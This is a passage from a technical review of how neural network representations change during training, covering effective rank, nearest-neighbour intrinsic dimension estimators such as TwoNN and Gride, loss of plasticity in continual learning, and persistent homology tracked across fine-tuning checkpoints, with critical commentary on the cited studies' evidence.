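| Full version | Rises, then falls |
| All tokens equally frequent | Keeps rising |
| Enough dimensions (3 for 4 tokens) | Keeps rising |
| Squared error instead of cross-entropy | Rises quickly, then levels off |

Three dimensions are enough for four tokens because the softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores.

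The squared-error result agrees with the older theory. When token frequencies were unequal, the toy model with squared error learned only about the most frequent tokens, much as a narrow linear network learns only the strongest modes. Cross-entropy probably gives a different result because it heavily penalises a near-zero probability for the correct token. A model that ignored a rare token would incur a large loss each time the token appeared, so there is always pressure to represent it.

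The results of the controls are also consistent with the image classifier that Kapil and Upla tracked, which had more dimensions than categories and showed no late compression. This is weak support, because the classifier differed from a language model in other ways too.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the toy model leaves out a lot. It has no attention or nonlinear layers. Its inputs are orthogonal, so learning about one doesn't directly change the features of another, whereas a language model's contexts overlap heavily. It also produces only one rise and one fall in dimension, while OLMo-2 7B showed signs of further cycles late in pretraining. The controls show which conditions the toy model needs, but a transformer may need different ones. A direct test would be to train transformers with a very small vocabulary, or on text with equalised token frequencies, and see whether compression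 disappears.

### Does effective rank predict which model is better?

Earlier research on Pythia suggested that a low-rank unembedding matrix harms small language models. This matrix is the final set of weights, which turns the last layer's representation into one score per token. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues tested the idea in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* by training 108 OLMo-style models, with 4 to 75 million parameters (not counting embeddings), on 8 to 128 billion tokens. For each model size, they varied the batch size (the number of sequences per weight update), the learning rate and the weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

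The effective rank of the unembedding matrix, computed from its singular values, was usually higher in models with lower loss. But models with almost the same loss could have very different effective ranks. The effective rank ranged from about 40% to 80% of the maximum among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, and from 10% to 80% among the 4-million-parameter models with a loss near 6.5.

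Training settings explained much of this variation. Larger batches consistently gave a higher rank, but the loss improved only up to a certain batch size and then got worse. Stronger weight decay also raised the rank, but the smallest models performed best with weak decay. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that good settings produce good models and that high rank is a by-product.

They ran the same tests on the effective rank of final-token representations. Before any adjustment, its Spearman correlation with loss was 0.77, so higher rank went with higher loss. The correlation for the unembedding matrix was −0.70. After they controlled for all the training settings, the correlations were −0.12 and −0.13, and neither was statistically significant.

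This is good evidence that effective rank adds little information beyond a model's size and settings, but it doesn't show that rank has no effect. If small batches lowered the rank and the low rank raised the loss, controlling for batch size would remove a real effect of rank along with any spurious association. The method of adjustment also matters, because removing only the effect of size and data predicted by a standard scaling law left the correlation for representations at 0.73. Kulkarni and colleagues describe their results as observational.

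Their most informative comparison involves Pythia-14M, whose loss rises near the end of training while the rank of its unembedding matrix drops sharply. They trained an OLMo model of the same size and configuration, except that its attention and feedforward layers ran sequentially instead of in parallel. Neither its loss nor its rank deteriorated. Another OLMo-14M run, with smaller batches and fewer tokens, ended with a much lower rank, but its loss still didn't rise late in training.

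Low rank is therefore not enough to cause the late deterioration. Kulkarni and colleagues also say that it isn't necessary, but the comparison includes no model that deteriorated while its rank stayed high, which would be needed to show this. The comparison also doesn't show whether a sudden drop in rank does harm that a gradual decline does not.

Rank did matter for quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. Some of the 4-million-parameter models had a very low unembedding rank but a good loss, and their performance deteriorated badly when Kulkarni and colleagues quantised them.

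These findings may not contradict those of Li and colleagues, who followed representations within each run, whereas Kulkarni and colleagues mainly compared the weights of finished models. Effective rank might track a model's development during training without indicating which finished model performs better. Across the 108 models, the rank of the representations also varied much less than the rank of the unembedding matrix, and the two were hardly correlated.

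The reply is fair, but it supports only a modest claim, since correlations within a run don't show that rank affects accuracy. Kulkarni and colleagues' literature review also states Li and colleagues' finding on memorisation backwards. Li and colleagues found that agreement with short-range word statistics grew while effective rank was rising.

### When higher dimension goes with higher accuracy

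*On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) reports a positive relationship between dimension and accuracy in image classifiers. Yadav measured the participation ratio of the final representations in 52 trained ImageNet models from 13 architecture families. Controlling for the number of parameters, the correlation between participation ratio and accuracy was 0.67 on ImageNet and 0.75 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

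The correlation had the opposite sign in language models that Yadav fine-tuned to classify text. Across eight models that judged whether a film review was positive or negative, it was −0.96. The best of these models had a participation ratio of 1.27 and the worst 4.43. Across four models that sorted pairs of sentences into three categories, the correlation was −0.94.

The number of categories may explain the reversal. Separating two categories takes one direction, and variance in any other direction doesn't help. An ImageNet model has to separate 1,000 categories, so a representation squeezed into a few directions would probably confuse many of them. If so, whether a rise in dimension is good depends on what the network has to distinguish.

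Even after controlling for the number of parameters, the ImageNet correlation could also reflect differences in layer width, training recipe or architecture, all of which could affect both dimension and accuracy. For example, Yadav trained two versions of ResNet18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10, and the less accurate one had the higher dimension. It reached 86.8% accuracy with a participation ratio of 9.8, while the other reached 94.4% with a ratio of 4.1.

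Yadav also trained 11 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and saved eight checkpoints of each. Early in training, before accuracy had settled, the participation ratio predicted final accuracy. But most of the 11 runs used different architectures, so the early participation ratio may mostly have reflected which architecture was being trained. The prediction would be useful if it held among runs of the same network.

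To test for causation, Yadav added random noise to the final representations of three trained classifiers. The participation ratio rose, accuracy fell, and the two changes had a correlation of −0.94. Yadav concludes that the geometry affects accuracy. But noise both spreads the points out and destroys information about which image produced them, so the lost information alone could explain the drop in accuracy. The sizes of the changes also don't fit a general rule. In ResNet18 the ratio rose by 219 and accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points, while in DenseNet121 the ratio rose by 666 and accuracy fell by 75.7 points.

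Yadav also did the opposite, deleting low-variance directions. Keeping only the 14 to 16 principal directions that account for 95% of the variance left CIFAR-10 accuracy almost unchanged in all three networks. The leading directions can therefore be enough for ten-way classification, but they were nearly useless for science questions when Li and colleagues ran a similar test on language models.

Neither of Yadav's interventions changes dimension during training. A closer test is to add a term to the training loss that acts directly on dimension, as researchers have done in experiments on grokking.

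### Falling rank and the ability to learn

Effective rank has a longer history as a warning sign in continual learning, where a network trains on one task after another. After many tasks, some networks learn new ones more slowly or perform worse on them, even if they still do well on earlier tasks. Researchers call this loss of plasticity.

Effective rank often falls as performance declines. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) describes four kinds of network, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, trained on a sequence of 40 small image tasks. As performance deteriorated, effective rank fell, and some units stopped responding or became copies of one another. The balance between these two failures depended on the architecture. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) reports that in an agent learning eight Atari games together, the effective rank of the activations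 also fell as performance collapsed.

A changing set of inputs can distort these measurements. In one experiment in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025), the number of image classes grew from 5 to 100. The number of dead neurons, which output zero for every test input, fell over time, partly because the growing test set gave each neuron more chances to respond. The researchers separated the effect of the changing data from that of long training by comparing the results with those of a network that they reset.

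Even when measured correctly, a high rank doesn't guarantee that a network can learn. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa et al., 2026) proves this with a small constructed example. The network has one hidden layer and receives n different inputs. Its representations vary equally along n − 2 directions, so with 100 inputs the effective rank is 98. But the new task's targets lie entirely outside those 98 directions and the output weights are all zero, so the gradient is exactly zero for every weight and the network never improves at any learning rate. A sufficiently wide network with random hidden weights would, with high probability, learn almost the whole task in one step.

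The example is artificial, and a real network would rarely be so completely stuck, but it shows a general limitation of effective rank. Effective rank depends only on the inputs and the weights, so it can't show whether the available directions are the ones the next task needs. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues propose a measure based on the size and consistency of the new task's gradients. Computing it requires some labelled data. In two standard continual learning experiments, it was more reliable than earlier measures at ranking checkpoints by their ability to learn.

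Language models can also lose plasticity. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens per language, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly its loss fell.

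The models with 5 and 12 million parameters began to learn Vietnamese more slowly immediately after the first cycle. The 83-million-parameter model declined only after the seventh. The largest model at first improved by more than 1.5%, but it too eventually declined. Some plasticity was also lost when the languages were mixed throughout, so abrupt task changes were not necessary for the loss. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues examined possible causes, including growing weights, inactive units and attention heads that were no longer useful, but found no single sign that could diagnose the problem.

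### Rising rank in a deteriorating model

*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) shows that a falling rank can fail badly as a warning sign when a language model receives further training, although the work on continual learning encourages people to treat it as one. Wang trained Qwen3-0.6B on Dolly, a set of instructions with answers, and deliberately damaged the training process in different ways, using three seeds for each. The measurements covered every token in a probe set of 256 held-out Dolly sequences.

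| Further training for 1,000 steps | Held-out loss | Effective rank (eigenvalues) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.53 | 175 |
| Learning rate 15 times higher | 3.15 | 183 |
| The same 8 examples repeated | 4.43 | 329 |

The model trained on eight repeated examples had by far the worst loss but the highest effective rank, almost twice that of the normal model. Its variance had moved from the leading direction into many smaller ones. With the high learning rate, the small rise in effective rank shown in the table was within the variation between seeds, and a version of effective rank based on singular values fell.

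Wang also damaged models partway through normal training and tested an alarm that watched five measures for changes in either direction. The alarm detected the damage in all nine cases, within 60 steps, but it also went off in all three undamaged runs. A simple threshold on held-out loss detected the damage earlier than the alarm in six cases, at the same time in two, and 10 steps later in one. Held-out loss therefore gives a faster and more reliable warning when held-out text is available. The direction in which the rank moves may then help identify the cause, since repeated data raised the rank and an excessive learning rate lowered the version based on singular values.

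## Intrinsic dimension estimated from nearest neighbours

A covariance spectrum describes a cloud in terms of straight directions, so it can give a misleading count of dimensions when the cloud is curved. Suppose each point has the 20 coordinates cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t and so on up to cos 10t and sin 10t, with t spread evenly around a full circle. The coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the effective rank is exactly 20. But the points all lie on one closed curve, which has an intrinsic dimension of 1 because the single number t locates any point on it. Similarly, a curved sheet has an intrinsic dimension of 2, however many directions it bends through.

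Effective rank can also be lower than intrinsic dimension. The lopsided cloud described earlier, with 90% of its variance along one of twenty directions, has an effective rank of about 1.9, but its intrinsic dimension is 20 because points can vary independently along all twenty directions.

Trained networks do produce curved clouds. In *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension*, Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained networks to imitate the controllers of simulated robots. In one network for a one-legged hopping robot, the last layer's representations had an intrinsic dimension of about 1 and formed a visibly bent line when plotted along their principal directions.

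### From two distances to a dimension

Most of the studies below use TwoNN, an estimator that Elena Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017. For each point, it uses only the distances to the nearest neighbour, r₁, and the second nearest, r₂.

The derivation assumes that, at least out to the second neighbour, the points lie at random and with uniform density on a nearly flat d-dimensional sheet. A ball of radius r in d dimensions has a volume proportional to r^d. Given r₂, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of that radius. For any m of at least 1, the chance that it lies within r₂/m of the centre is the ratio of the two volumes:

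P(r₂/r₁ > m) = (r₂/m)^d / r₂^d = m^(−d).

The density has dropped out, so there is no need to estimate it. Writing m as e^s gives

P(ln(r₂/r₁) > s) = e^(−ds),

which is an exponential distribution with mean 1/d. The estimate is therefore one over the average log ratio, or

d̂ = n / Σ ln(r₂/r₁)

for n points. If the mean log ratio is 0.1, the estimated dimension is 10. Some researchers fit a straight line to the distribution of the log ratios instead, which gives nearly the same answer when there are many points.

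Doubling every activation doubles both distances, so the estimate, like effective rank, stays the same.

In a high-dimensional ball, most of the volume is close to the surface, so a point's two nearest neighbours tend to be at similar distances from it. The median ratio of the second distance to the first is 2^(1/d), where d is the intrinsic dimension. This is 2 in one dimension, 1.41 in two, 1.07 in ten and 1.014 in fifty, so high estimates depend on very small differences between distances.

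### The scale of a neighbourhood

When data are noisy, the correct intrinsic dimension depends on the scale at which it is measured. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, Doimo (2025) placed 20,000 points on a spiral in a plane and added a little random noise to each coordinate. TwoNN gave a dimension of 2 when the distance between neighbouring points was smaller than the typical size of the noise, because at that scale the noise scatters the points across the plane. It gave 1 when the distance was more than about ten times that size.

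One can increase the scale by discarding points at random, which pushes the remaining neighbours further apart but wastes data. Gride, an estimator that Doimo helped to develop, keeps all the points and looks at more distant neighbours. It uses the ratio μ of the distance to the 2k-th neighbour to the distance to the k-th. Under the same assumptions as before, the probability density of this ratio is

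p(μ) = d(μ^d − 1)^(k−1) / [B(k, k) · μ^((2k−1)d+1)],

where the beta function B(k, k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Setting k to 1 gives TwoNN. For larger k there is no simple formula for the estimate, so a program searches for the value of d that makes the observed ratios most probable. The researcher repeats this for k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and looks for a range of scales over which the answer stays the same.

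Gride is accurate in low dimensions but underestimates high ones. Doimo tested it on 32,000 points spread uniformly through cubes of known dimension. For the two-dimensional cube, it estimated 1.97 from the first and second neighbours and 1.98 from the 16th and 32nd. For the fifty-dimensional cube, the corresponding estimates were 34 and 30. Most points in a high-dimensional cube are close to its boundary, where they have no neighbours on one side.

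The error bars don't include this kind of error. In another test, on a two-dimensional cloud, using the 256th and 512th neighbours gave an estimated dimension of 1.930 ± 0.001. Using more distant neighbours reduces the statistical uncertainty but makes the assumption of uniform density less realistic.

TwoNN and Gride normally give one value for a whole cloud, though a cloud may have different dimensions in different places. In *Less is More*, Ruppik and colleagues (2025) instead applied TwoNN separately to the neighbourhood of each token's representation. They typically sampled 60,000 tokens from 7,000 sequences, took each token's 128 nearest neighbours, estimated the dimension of each neighbourhood, and averaged the results. Because the average depends on the sample size and neighbourhood size, they recommend tracking its change from the start of a run and advise against comparing its values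 across architectures.

### Training from scratch

Doimo measured ResNet152, an image classifier with about 150 layers, at seven points in a 90-epoch run on ImageNet. The dimension estimates used 90,000 images and the distances from each point to its second and fourth nearest neighbours. In the untrained network, the estimated dimension fell from 45 to 18 across the layers. It rose quickly throughout the network in the first 8 to 13 epochs, then fell steadily in later layers but stayed stable in roughly the first 10 to 30.

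The late decline, which took up most of the run, therefore occurred in only part of the network and followed a rise. The measurements come from a single run, with none between epochs 13 and 55, so they are too coarse to link the decline to a particular event in training, such as a cut in the learning rate.

An earlier comparison of trained classifiers found that those with a lower dimension in the last hidden layer were more accurate. Doimo looked for the same relationship among classes within ResNet152. The dimension of the outputs for a single class ranged from 13 to 29, but it was only very weakly correlated with the network's accuracy on that class.

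The dimension changed differently in Image GPT, a transformer that generates images one pixel at a time. In its largest version, with 48 layers, a peak had formed around layer 12 by about 260,000 training steps. A second peak then grew around layer 40, where the estimate rose from about 24 to 28 by the end of training at one million steps. The estimate fell slightly in the layers between the peaks. Image GPT's later layers have to recover the detail needed to predict pixels rather than sort images into classes, which may explain why their dimension rose while that of a classifier's later layers fell.

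The main evidence for language models is an older paper, *The Shape of Learning* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2023). It applied TwoNN to tokens from Wikipedia at successive checkpoints of Pythia-2.8B, TinyLlama-1.1B and four Bloom models. The dimension, averaged over layers, rose sharply and later declined, with timing that did not match the learning rate warmup.

This resembles the expansion and compression that Li and colleagues later found in effective rank, but neither result replicates the other. Razzhigaev and colleagues pooled tokens from every position and averaged over layers, whereas Li and colleagues used final tokens at the last layer. Razzhigaev and colleagues also found that the share of variance along the leading direction grew during training and then levelled off. Early in training, therefore, the clouds apparently became more elongated overall while their nearest-neighbour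 dimension rose.

### Regression, where the target has a dimension too

Regression targets are lists of continuous values rather than class labels, so they form a cloud of points with its own intrinsic dimension, which can be compared with that of the representations. For example, the network for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, predicts six joint torques, whose estimated dimension is 5.27.

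In the training runs that Andriopoulos and colleagues plotted, the dimension of the last layer fell steadily until the network converged, whether it ended below or above the target's dimension. Performance depended on the dimension at which it stopped falling. All the runs used the same seed, so it isn't clear how much the curves would vary with other seeds.

| Final dimension of the last layer | Training data | Error on new data |
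|---|---|---|
| Below the target's | Any | Rises as the dimension falls |
| Above the target's | Scarce, or with noisy targets | Lowest close to the target's dimension |
| Above the target's | Plentiful, with clean targets | Keeps falling as the dimension rises |

A geometric argument supports the first row. A smooth function can't map a manifold onto one of higher dimension. For example, it can't stretch a line to cover a surface. So if the last layer's representations really have fewer dimensions than the targets, there must be some targets the network can't produce, whatever its output weights are.

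The argument concerns true dimension, while the experiments measured estimates. This matters less here because the estimates are mostly below 10, where bias is smaller, and they levelled off as more points were sampled. A more serious problem is that Andriopoulos and colleagues varied the dimension mainly through weight decay. Strong weight decay also limits how well a network can fit its data in other ways, so it could raise the error and lower the dimension without one causing the other. They found similar patterns with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, but dropout is also regularisation and has the same problem.

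### Fine-tuned language models

Janapati and Ji (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-13B on eight tasks, including judging the sentiment of reviews and answering multiple-choice questions. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. Each task had 1,000 training examples. After each of 15 epochs, they applied TwoNN to the representations of the final tokens of the training prompts and of 5,000 validation prompts.

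The dimension, averaged over layers, sometimes fell at first but then generally rose, with the largest changes in the later layers. Earlier work had suggested choosing the checkpoint with the highest dimension, because dimension had tracked validation accuracy on question-answering tasks. Janapati and Ji found that this relationship didn't hold in general. In some runs, validation accuracy rose a great deal while the dimension dropped.

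Ruppik and colleagues more often saw the dimension fall. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model that predicts masked words, on MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about tasks such as booking a hotel. The average local dimension dropped by 1.19 standard deviations on held-out MultiWOZ dialogues but changed by only about 0.1 on Wikipedia and Reddit text. Tracking the dimension with only Wikipedia as the probe set would have shown almost no change.

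They then followed two tasks epoch by epoch. The first was dialogue state tracking, in which a model keeps an up-to-date record of what the user wants. Over six seeds, the validation loss reached its minimum after about 7,500 batches, normally a reason to stop training. But the model was still getting the whole record right more often, and the local dimension was still falling. Both levelled off at around 25,000 batches.

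Many quantities level off when a network converges, so the shared plateau isn't very informative. The disagreement at 7,500 batches is more informative, because the dimension was a better guide than the validation loss at that point. The dimension also behaved much the same on training data as on held-out data, so it needed no labelled validation set. With labels, though, the accuracy score would have given the same guidance.

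The second task was to sort utterances into seven emotions. The average local dimension fell from 9.94 to about 7.25 in the first epoch, then rose to about 8 by the end of the eighth. The validation loss also rose after the first epoch, which suggests overfitting. A score that weights all emotions equally improved until about the third epoch, while one that gives common emotions more weight declined after the second. The rise in dimension therefore coincided with a shift in performance between common and rare emotions as well as with possible overfitting.

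This may partly reconcile the two sets of results. Janapati and Ji note that their models tended to overfit after about four epochs, so much of their 15-epoch record covers the stage at which the emotion classifier's dimension was also rising. But the studies used different models, training methods, layers and tokens, and nobody has varied these one at a time. Ruppik and colleagues propose a drop in dimension as a practical sign of better generalisation, and they also saw a drop when small transformers grokked modular addition. Given the Llama results, this sign holds at best for particular setups.

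### Is it really dimension?

*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) argues that TwoNN, Gride and related estimators don't track the true dimension of a representation. The argument starts from the definition of dimension that these estimators target. Let P(r) be the probability that a random point falls within distance r of a given point. The dimension at that point is the limit of log P(r) / log r as r shrinks to zero. On a surface, for example, P(r) shrinks in proportion to r², so the limit is 2.

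Nearly every layer of a neural network is Lipschitz, meaning it stretches distances by at most a fixed factor L. (Standard attention is Lipschitz only if its inputs are bounded.) Such a layer sends every point within r of an input to a point within Lr of the output. The ball of radius Lr around the output therefore contains at least as much probability as the ball of radius r around the input. The factor L makes no difference as r goes to zero, so the dimension at the output can't exceed the dimension at the input.

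The true dimension therefore cannot increase from one layer to the next. Yet published estimates for trained networks typically rise over the early layers. Schulte and Rügamer found the same rise in three language models, and in image classifiers even when they measured each class separately. These curves go up where the true value can only fall or stay level, so they can't be defended in the usual way, as estimates that are too low but still move in the right direction.

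A language model's vocabulary is finite, so the set of all finite prompts is countable, and so is the set of representations they produce. Under this definition, a countable set of points has dimension zero, so the representations at every layer of every language model have dimension zero at every checkpoint.

The theorem compares layers within one network, so it doesn't rule out a rise or fall at the same layer between two checkpoints, but it does undermine the usual interpretation of such changes. Dimension in the strict sense doesn't depend on size, so a direction squeezed to a millionth of its former width still counts in full, and training would have to flatten it completely to lower the dimension. The declines in ResNet152 and the regression networks are more likely to be changes at the scale of the distances between neighbouring sample points.

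One reply is that most researchers don't want the strict definition. Doimo's noisy spiral is two-dimensional at a small enough scale, but it is more useful to call it one-dimensional. This reply justifies using the estimators to describe shape at a chosen scale, but a TwoNN estimate of 12 still wouldn't show that a network uses twelve coordinates.

### What moves the estimate

Schulte and Rügamer then looked for what causes the rise across layers. They passed 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushed their ratios towards 1. For example, if every point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 1.0 and 1.2, TwoNN estimates a dimension of 5.5. Adding 1 to both distances raises the estimate to 10.5.

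Layer width can't explain this, since it is constant within each language model, and the average angle between representations didn't change much. The lengths of the representations did grow, closely tracking the neighbour distances, and Schulte and Rügamer treat this expansion as a driving force. It can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying every representation by the same number leaves all the ratios between neighbour distances unchanged, and in the image classifiers the lengths tended to shrink across layers.

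Their other candidate, the entropy of the covariance eigenvalues (the logarithm of effective rank), is more convincing. It rose and fell across layers in much the same way as the estimated dimension in language models, convolutional networks and vision transformers. They suggest that the published curves mostly reflect how variance is spread over linear directions. The evidence is a resemblance between curves, and the circular example at the start of this section shows that the two measures can disagree. But a study that reports only TwoNN may be describing the same change as one that reports only effective rank.

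The spacing of the points also affects the estimate. In *IDEST*, Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026) placed up to 200 points at even intervals along a helix, a one-dimensional curve. TwoNN's estimate grew without limit as they added points, because a point on the curve has one neighbour on each side at almost the same distance, so the log ratio is close to zero and its inverse is very large. The related maximum likelihood estimator, which uses more neighbours, also gave the wrong dimension.

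They prefer an estimator that uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the points. In d dimensions, the length of this tree grows in proportion to n^((d−1)/d), where n is the number of points. On a curve, the length hardly changes as n grows, which gives a dimension of 1, and on a surface it grows as the square root of n, which gives 2. This method correctly gave 1 for the helix.

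Real representations are unevenly spaced, but some training methods are designed to spread them out. More even spacing would raise TwoNN's estimate even if the points stayed on the same curve or sheet. Noise also raises the estimate. When Ruppik and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each of the 768 coordinates of RoBERTa's representations, the estimated dimension rose by more than 1.

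### Reading a falling curve

Strictly, a fall in TwoNN means that the average log ratio of second-neighbour to first-neighbour distance has grown. In the emotion classifier, TwoNN fell from 9.94 to 7.25. In a uniform cloud, that drop would mean that the second neighbour is typically about 10% further away than the first, up from about 7%. The arrangement of the points has changed, whatever their true dimension is.

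A fall in the TwoNN estimate during training has at least two possible causes. The points may have come to vary mainly along fewer directions within each neighbourhood, which is what people usually mean by compression. Or they may have become clumpier. If training pulls pairs of similar inputs together until the distance from each point to its nearest neighbour is a hundredth of the distance to its second nearest, TwoNN gives about 0.2, even if the pairs are still spread through many dimensions. Near-duplicates in the probe set can have the same effect.

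Repeating the estimate at several scales with Gride helps distinguish these cases. Tight pairs strongly affect the distances to the first and second neighbours but affect those to the 16th and 32nd much less. A fall at every scale is better evidence that the variation has narrowed, especially if effective rank within small neighbourhoods falls too.

The size of the fall in estimated dimension is harder to interpret. Gride gave 34 for a true dimension of 50 but almost exactly 2 for a true dimension of 2, so the same drop in the estimate can correspond to different drops in the true dimension, depending on where it starts. Researchers can check this by running the estimator on artificial clouds of known dimension with the same number of points, though the result will apply only if the artificial points have a similar density and spacing to the real ones. Comparing the estimate with that of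 a second cloud measured the same way, as Andriopoulos and colleagues did with the regression targets, is more informative than interpreting it alone.

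## Persistent homology computed at successive checkpoints

TwoNN uses only each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours, so it can't show whether a cloud forms separate clusters or a ring. Persistent homology can, because it starts from the distances between all pairs of points. Most researchers use the Vietoris–Rips construction, which draws an edge between any two points no further apart than a chosen scale, ε. It fills in a triangle once it has drawn all three edges, and follows the same rule for tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional equivalents. The scale increases from zero until edges connect every pair.

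### Four corners of a square

Four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 form four separate components while ε is below 1. At ε = 1, the four sides appear. They merge the four components into one, so three components disappear, and they form a loop around the empty space inside. At ε = √2, or about 1.41, the two diagonals appear. Every triangle now has its three edges, so the triangles fill in and the loop disappears.

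A feature's birth is the scale at which it appears, its death is the scale at which it disappears, and its persistence is the difference between the two. The loop has a persistence of √2 − 1, or about 0.41. All the components are born at scale 0. Three die at scale 1, and the last one never dies. A persistence diagram plots each feature as a point, with birth on one axis and death on the other. Short-lived features lie close to the diagonal, where birth equals death, and researchers usually treat them as noise.

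Betti numbers describe a single scale, but other summaries cover all scales. Total persistence is the sum of the lifetimes, and maximum persistence is the longest lifetime. Persistence entropy is the entropy of the lifetimes' shares of the total, so it is highest when all lifetimes are equal. *Persistent Entropy as a Detector of Phase Transitions* (2026) tracks persistence entropy for the filters of a convolutional network during training.

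Doubling the square's side length moves the loop's birth to 2 and its death to 2.83, which doubles its persistence to 0.83. Growth in the activations alone can therefore look like new topology. The ratio of death to birth is safer to track because it stays at 1.41.

### From diagrams to a speed

To compare two checkpoints, researchers usually compute a Wasserstein distance between their persistence diagrams. The calculation pairs each feature in one diagram with a feature in the other or, if the feature is treated as having no counterpart, with the nearest point on the diagonal. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible sum of the distances between paired points, over all such pairings. A version of order p raises each distance to the power p before adding, then takes the p-th root of the sum. The related bottleneck distance minimizes the largest distance between paired points instead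 of the sum.

Pairing the small square's loop with the large square's loop gives a total of 1.73, because the birth moves by 1 and the death by 1.41. Pairing each loop with the diagonal gives a total of only 0.29 + 0.59 = 0.88. The distance is therefore 0.88, and the best matching represents the doubling as the loss of one loop and the arrival of another.

This calculation uses the ordinary straight-line distance between points, as Gogulapati does. *TopoTuner* (2026), which uses topology to guide fine-tuning, instead takes the larger of the changes in birth and death. That would give 0.62 for the two squares, so distances from different papers are comparable only if they use the same definition.

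Dividing the distance between consecutive diagrams by the number of training steps between them gives a speed of topological change. This speed does not depend on which input occupies which position. If two inputs at neighbouring corners of the square swapped places, the diagram would stay the same, so the speed would be zero even though the representations had changed.

Zigzag persistence can follow an individual loop across checkpoints more reliably. Ordinary persistent homology requires each complex (the points with their edges and triangles) to contain the previous one. This is true as ε grows, but not from one checkpoint to the next. The zigzag method links two complexes through their union or their intersection. If the same inputs form a loop in both complexes and in their intersection, it makes sense to count it as one loop that survived.

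In *Zigzag Persistence of Large Language Models Representations*, Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) used intersections to follow features from layer to layer in trained language models. *Geometric Realizations of Capability Spaces of Large Models and Zigzag Persistent Homology* proposes a similar method for checkpoints, but its complexes represent which skills a model has reliably learned, and its worked example has only four stages.

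### Four language models during fine-tuning

In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra and colleagues measured the speed of topological change in four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. TinyLlama-1.1B, Gemma-3-1B and Mistral-7B were base models, trained only to predict text. Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, had already been trained to follow instructions. The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune each model on human-preferred answers from the helpful part of an Anthropic dataset, the harmless part, or a mixture of the two.

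The main results come from the fourth of the five layers measured and use 250 harmful requests, one of three equal groups in the 750-prompt probe set. Malhotra and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 5 steps for the first 50 steps, in addition to widely spaced checkpoints over 300 or 400 steps.

In all four models, the loops changed fastest near the start of training, and then the change slowed. The fastest change came later in the two smallest models. For three of the models, the paper also reports when the output probabilities changed fastest.

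| Model | Peak step for loops (helpful, harmless, mixed) | Peak step for outputs (same order) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 15, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20 |
| Phi-3-mini | 10, 5, 5 | 15, 10, 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 5, 10, 5 | 10, 10, 10 |

Four of these nine runs peaked in the first measured interval, so their checkpoints show a decline but no rise. In Gemma, TinyLlama and Mistral, the curves were nearly the same across three seeds.

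To test whether the change was concentrated early, Malhotra and colleagues computed the share of it that fell in the first third of the checkpoints. They then shuffled the order of the checkpoints about 2,000 times and recomputed the share each time. The true order gave a significantly larger share in 11 of 12 combinations of model and training data, the exception being Gemma trained on helpful answers.

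This rules out movement spread evenly over training, but ordinary convergence would also pass the test. If a model covered half the remaining distance to its final state in each of nine intervals between checkpoints, about 88% of its movement would fall in the first three, even without a special phase of reorganisation.

### What the objectives and refusals show

The three kinds of training data produced almost the same changes during the early peak. Malhotra and colleagues compared them with a permutation test over nine runs per model and found no significant difference (p = 0.998, 0.92 and 0.93). Three p-values this close to 1 are odd, since chance alone would spread them between 0 and 1. Each kind of data used the same three seeds, and the p-values may be high because runs with the same seed resembled each other. If so, the test would have had trouble detecting a real difference.

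By the end of training, the objectives had separated. In Gemma, a few summaries of loop persistence differed by one to two standard deviations between the two most distinct objectives. All three objectives moved the summaries in similar directions, and harmless training generally moved them furthest. But the additional seeds covered only the early window, so the late separation is based on one run per objective, and two runs on the same data with different seeds might have ended just as far apart.

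Refusal rates on harmful prompts stayed at about 2–3% in the base models but rose to between 8% and 40% in Phi-3-mini. Malhotra and colleagues conclude that topology reveals changes that coarse measures of behaviour miss. But the refusal test used only 60 prompts, so 2–3% is one or two refusals. As the table shows, the output probabilities also changed, and they changed fastest at the same checkpoint as the loops or at the next one. The topological measurements therefore showed the change at most five steps before the output probabilities did.

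### Simpler measures detect the peak too

Malhotra and colleagues also tracked each cloud's total variance, the average distance between its points and the movement of its centre. All three showed the early peak but returned to their baselines soon afterwards, by about step 35 in Gemma, while the topological speed stayed higher. The topological measure may therefore have detected continuing change that the others did not.

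But the measures also respond differently to small, unrelated movements of the points. These movements mostly cancel out in the position of the centre, whereas the Wasserstein distance adds up the small changes they cause in many short-lived loops. A fairer comparison would include the average distance that each prompt's representation moved, because the movements don't cancel out in that average either.

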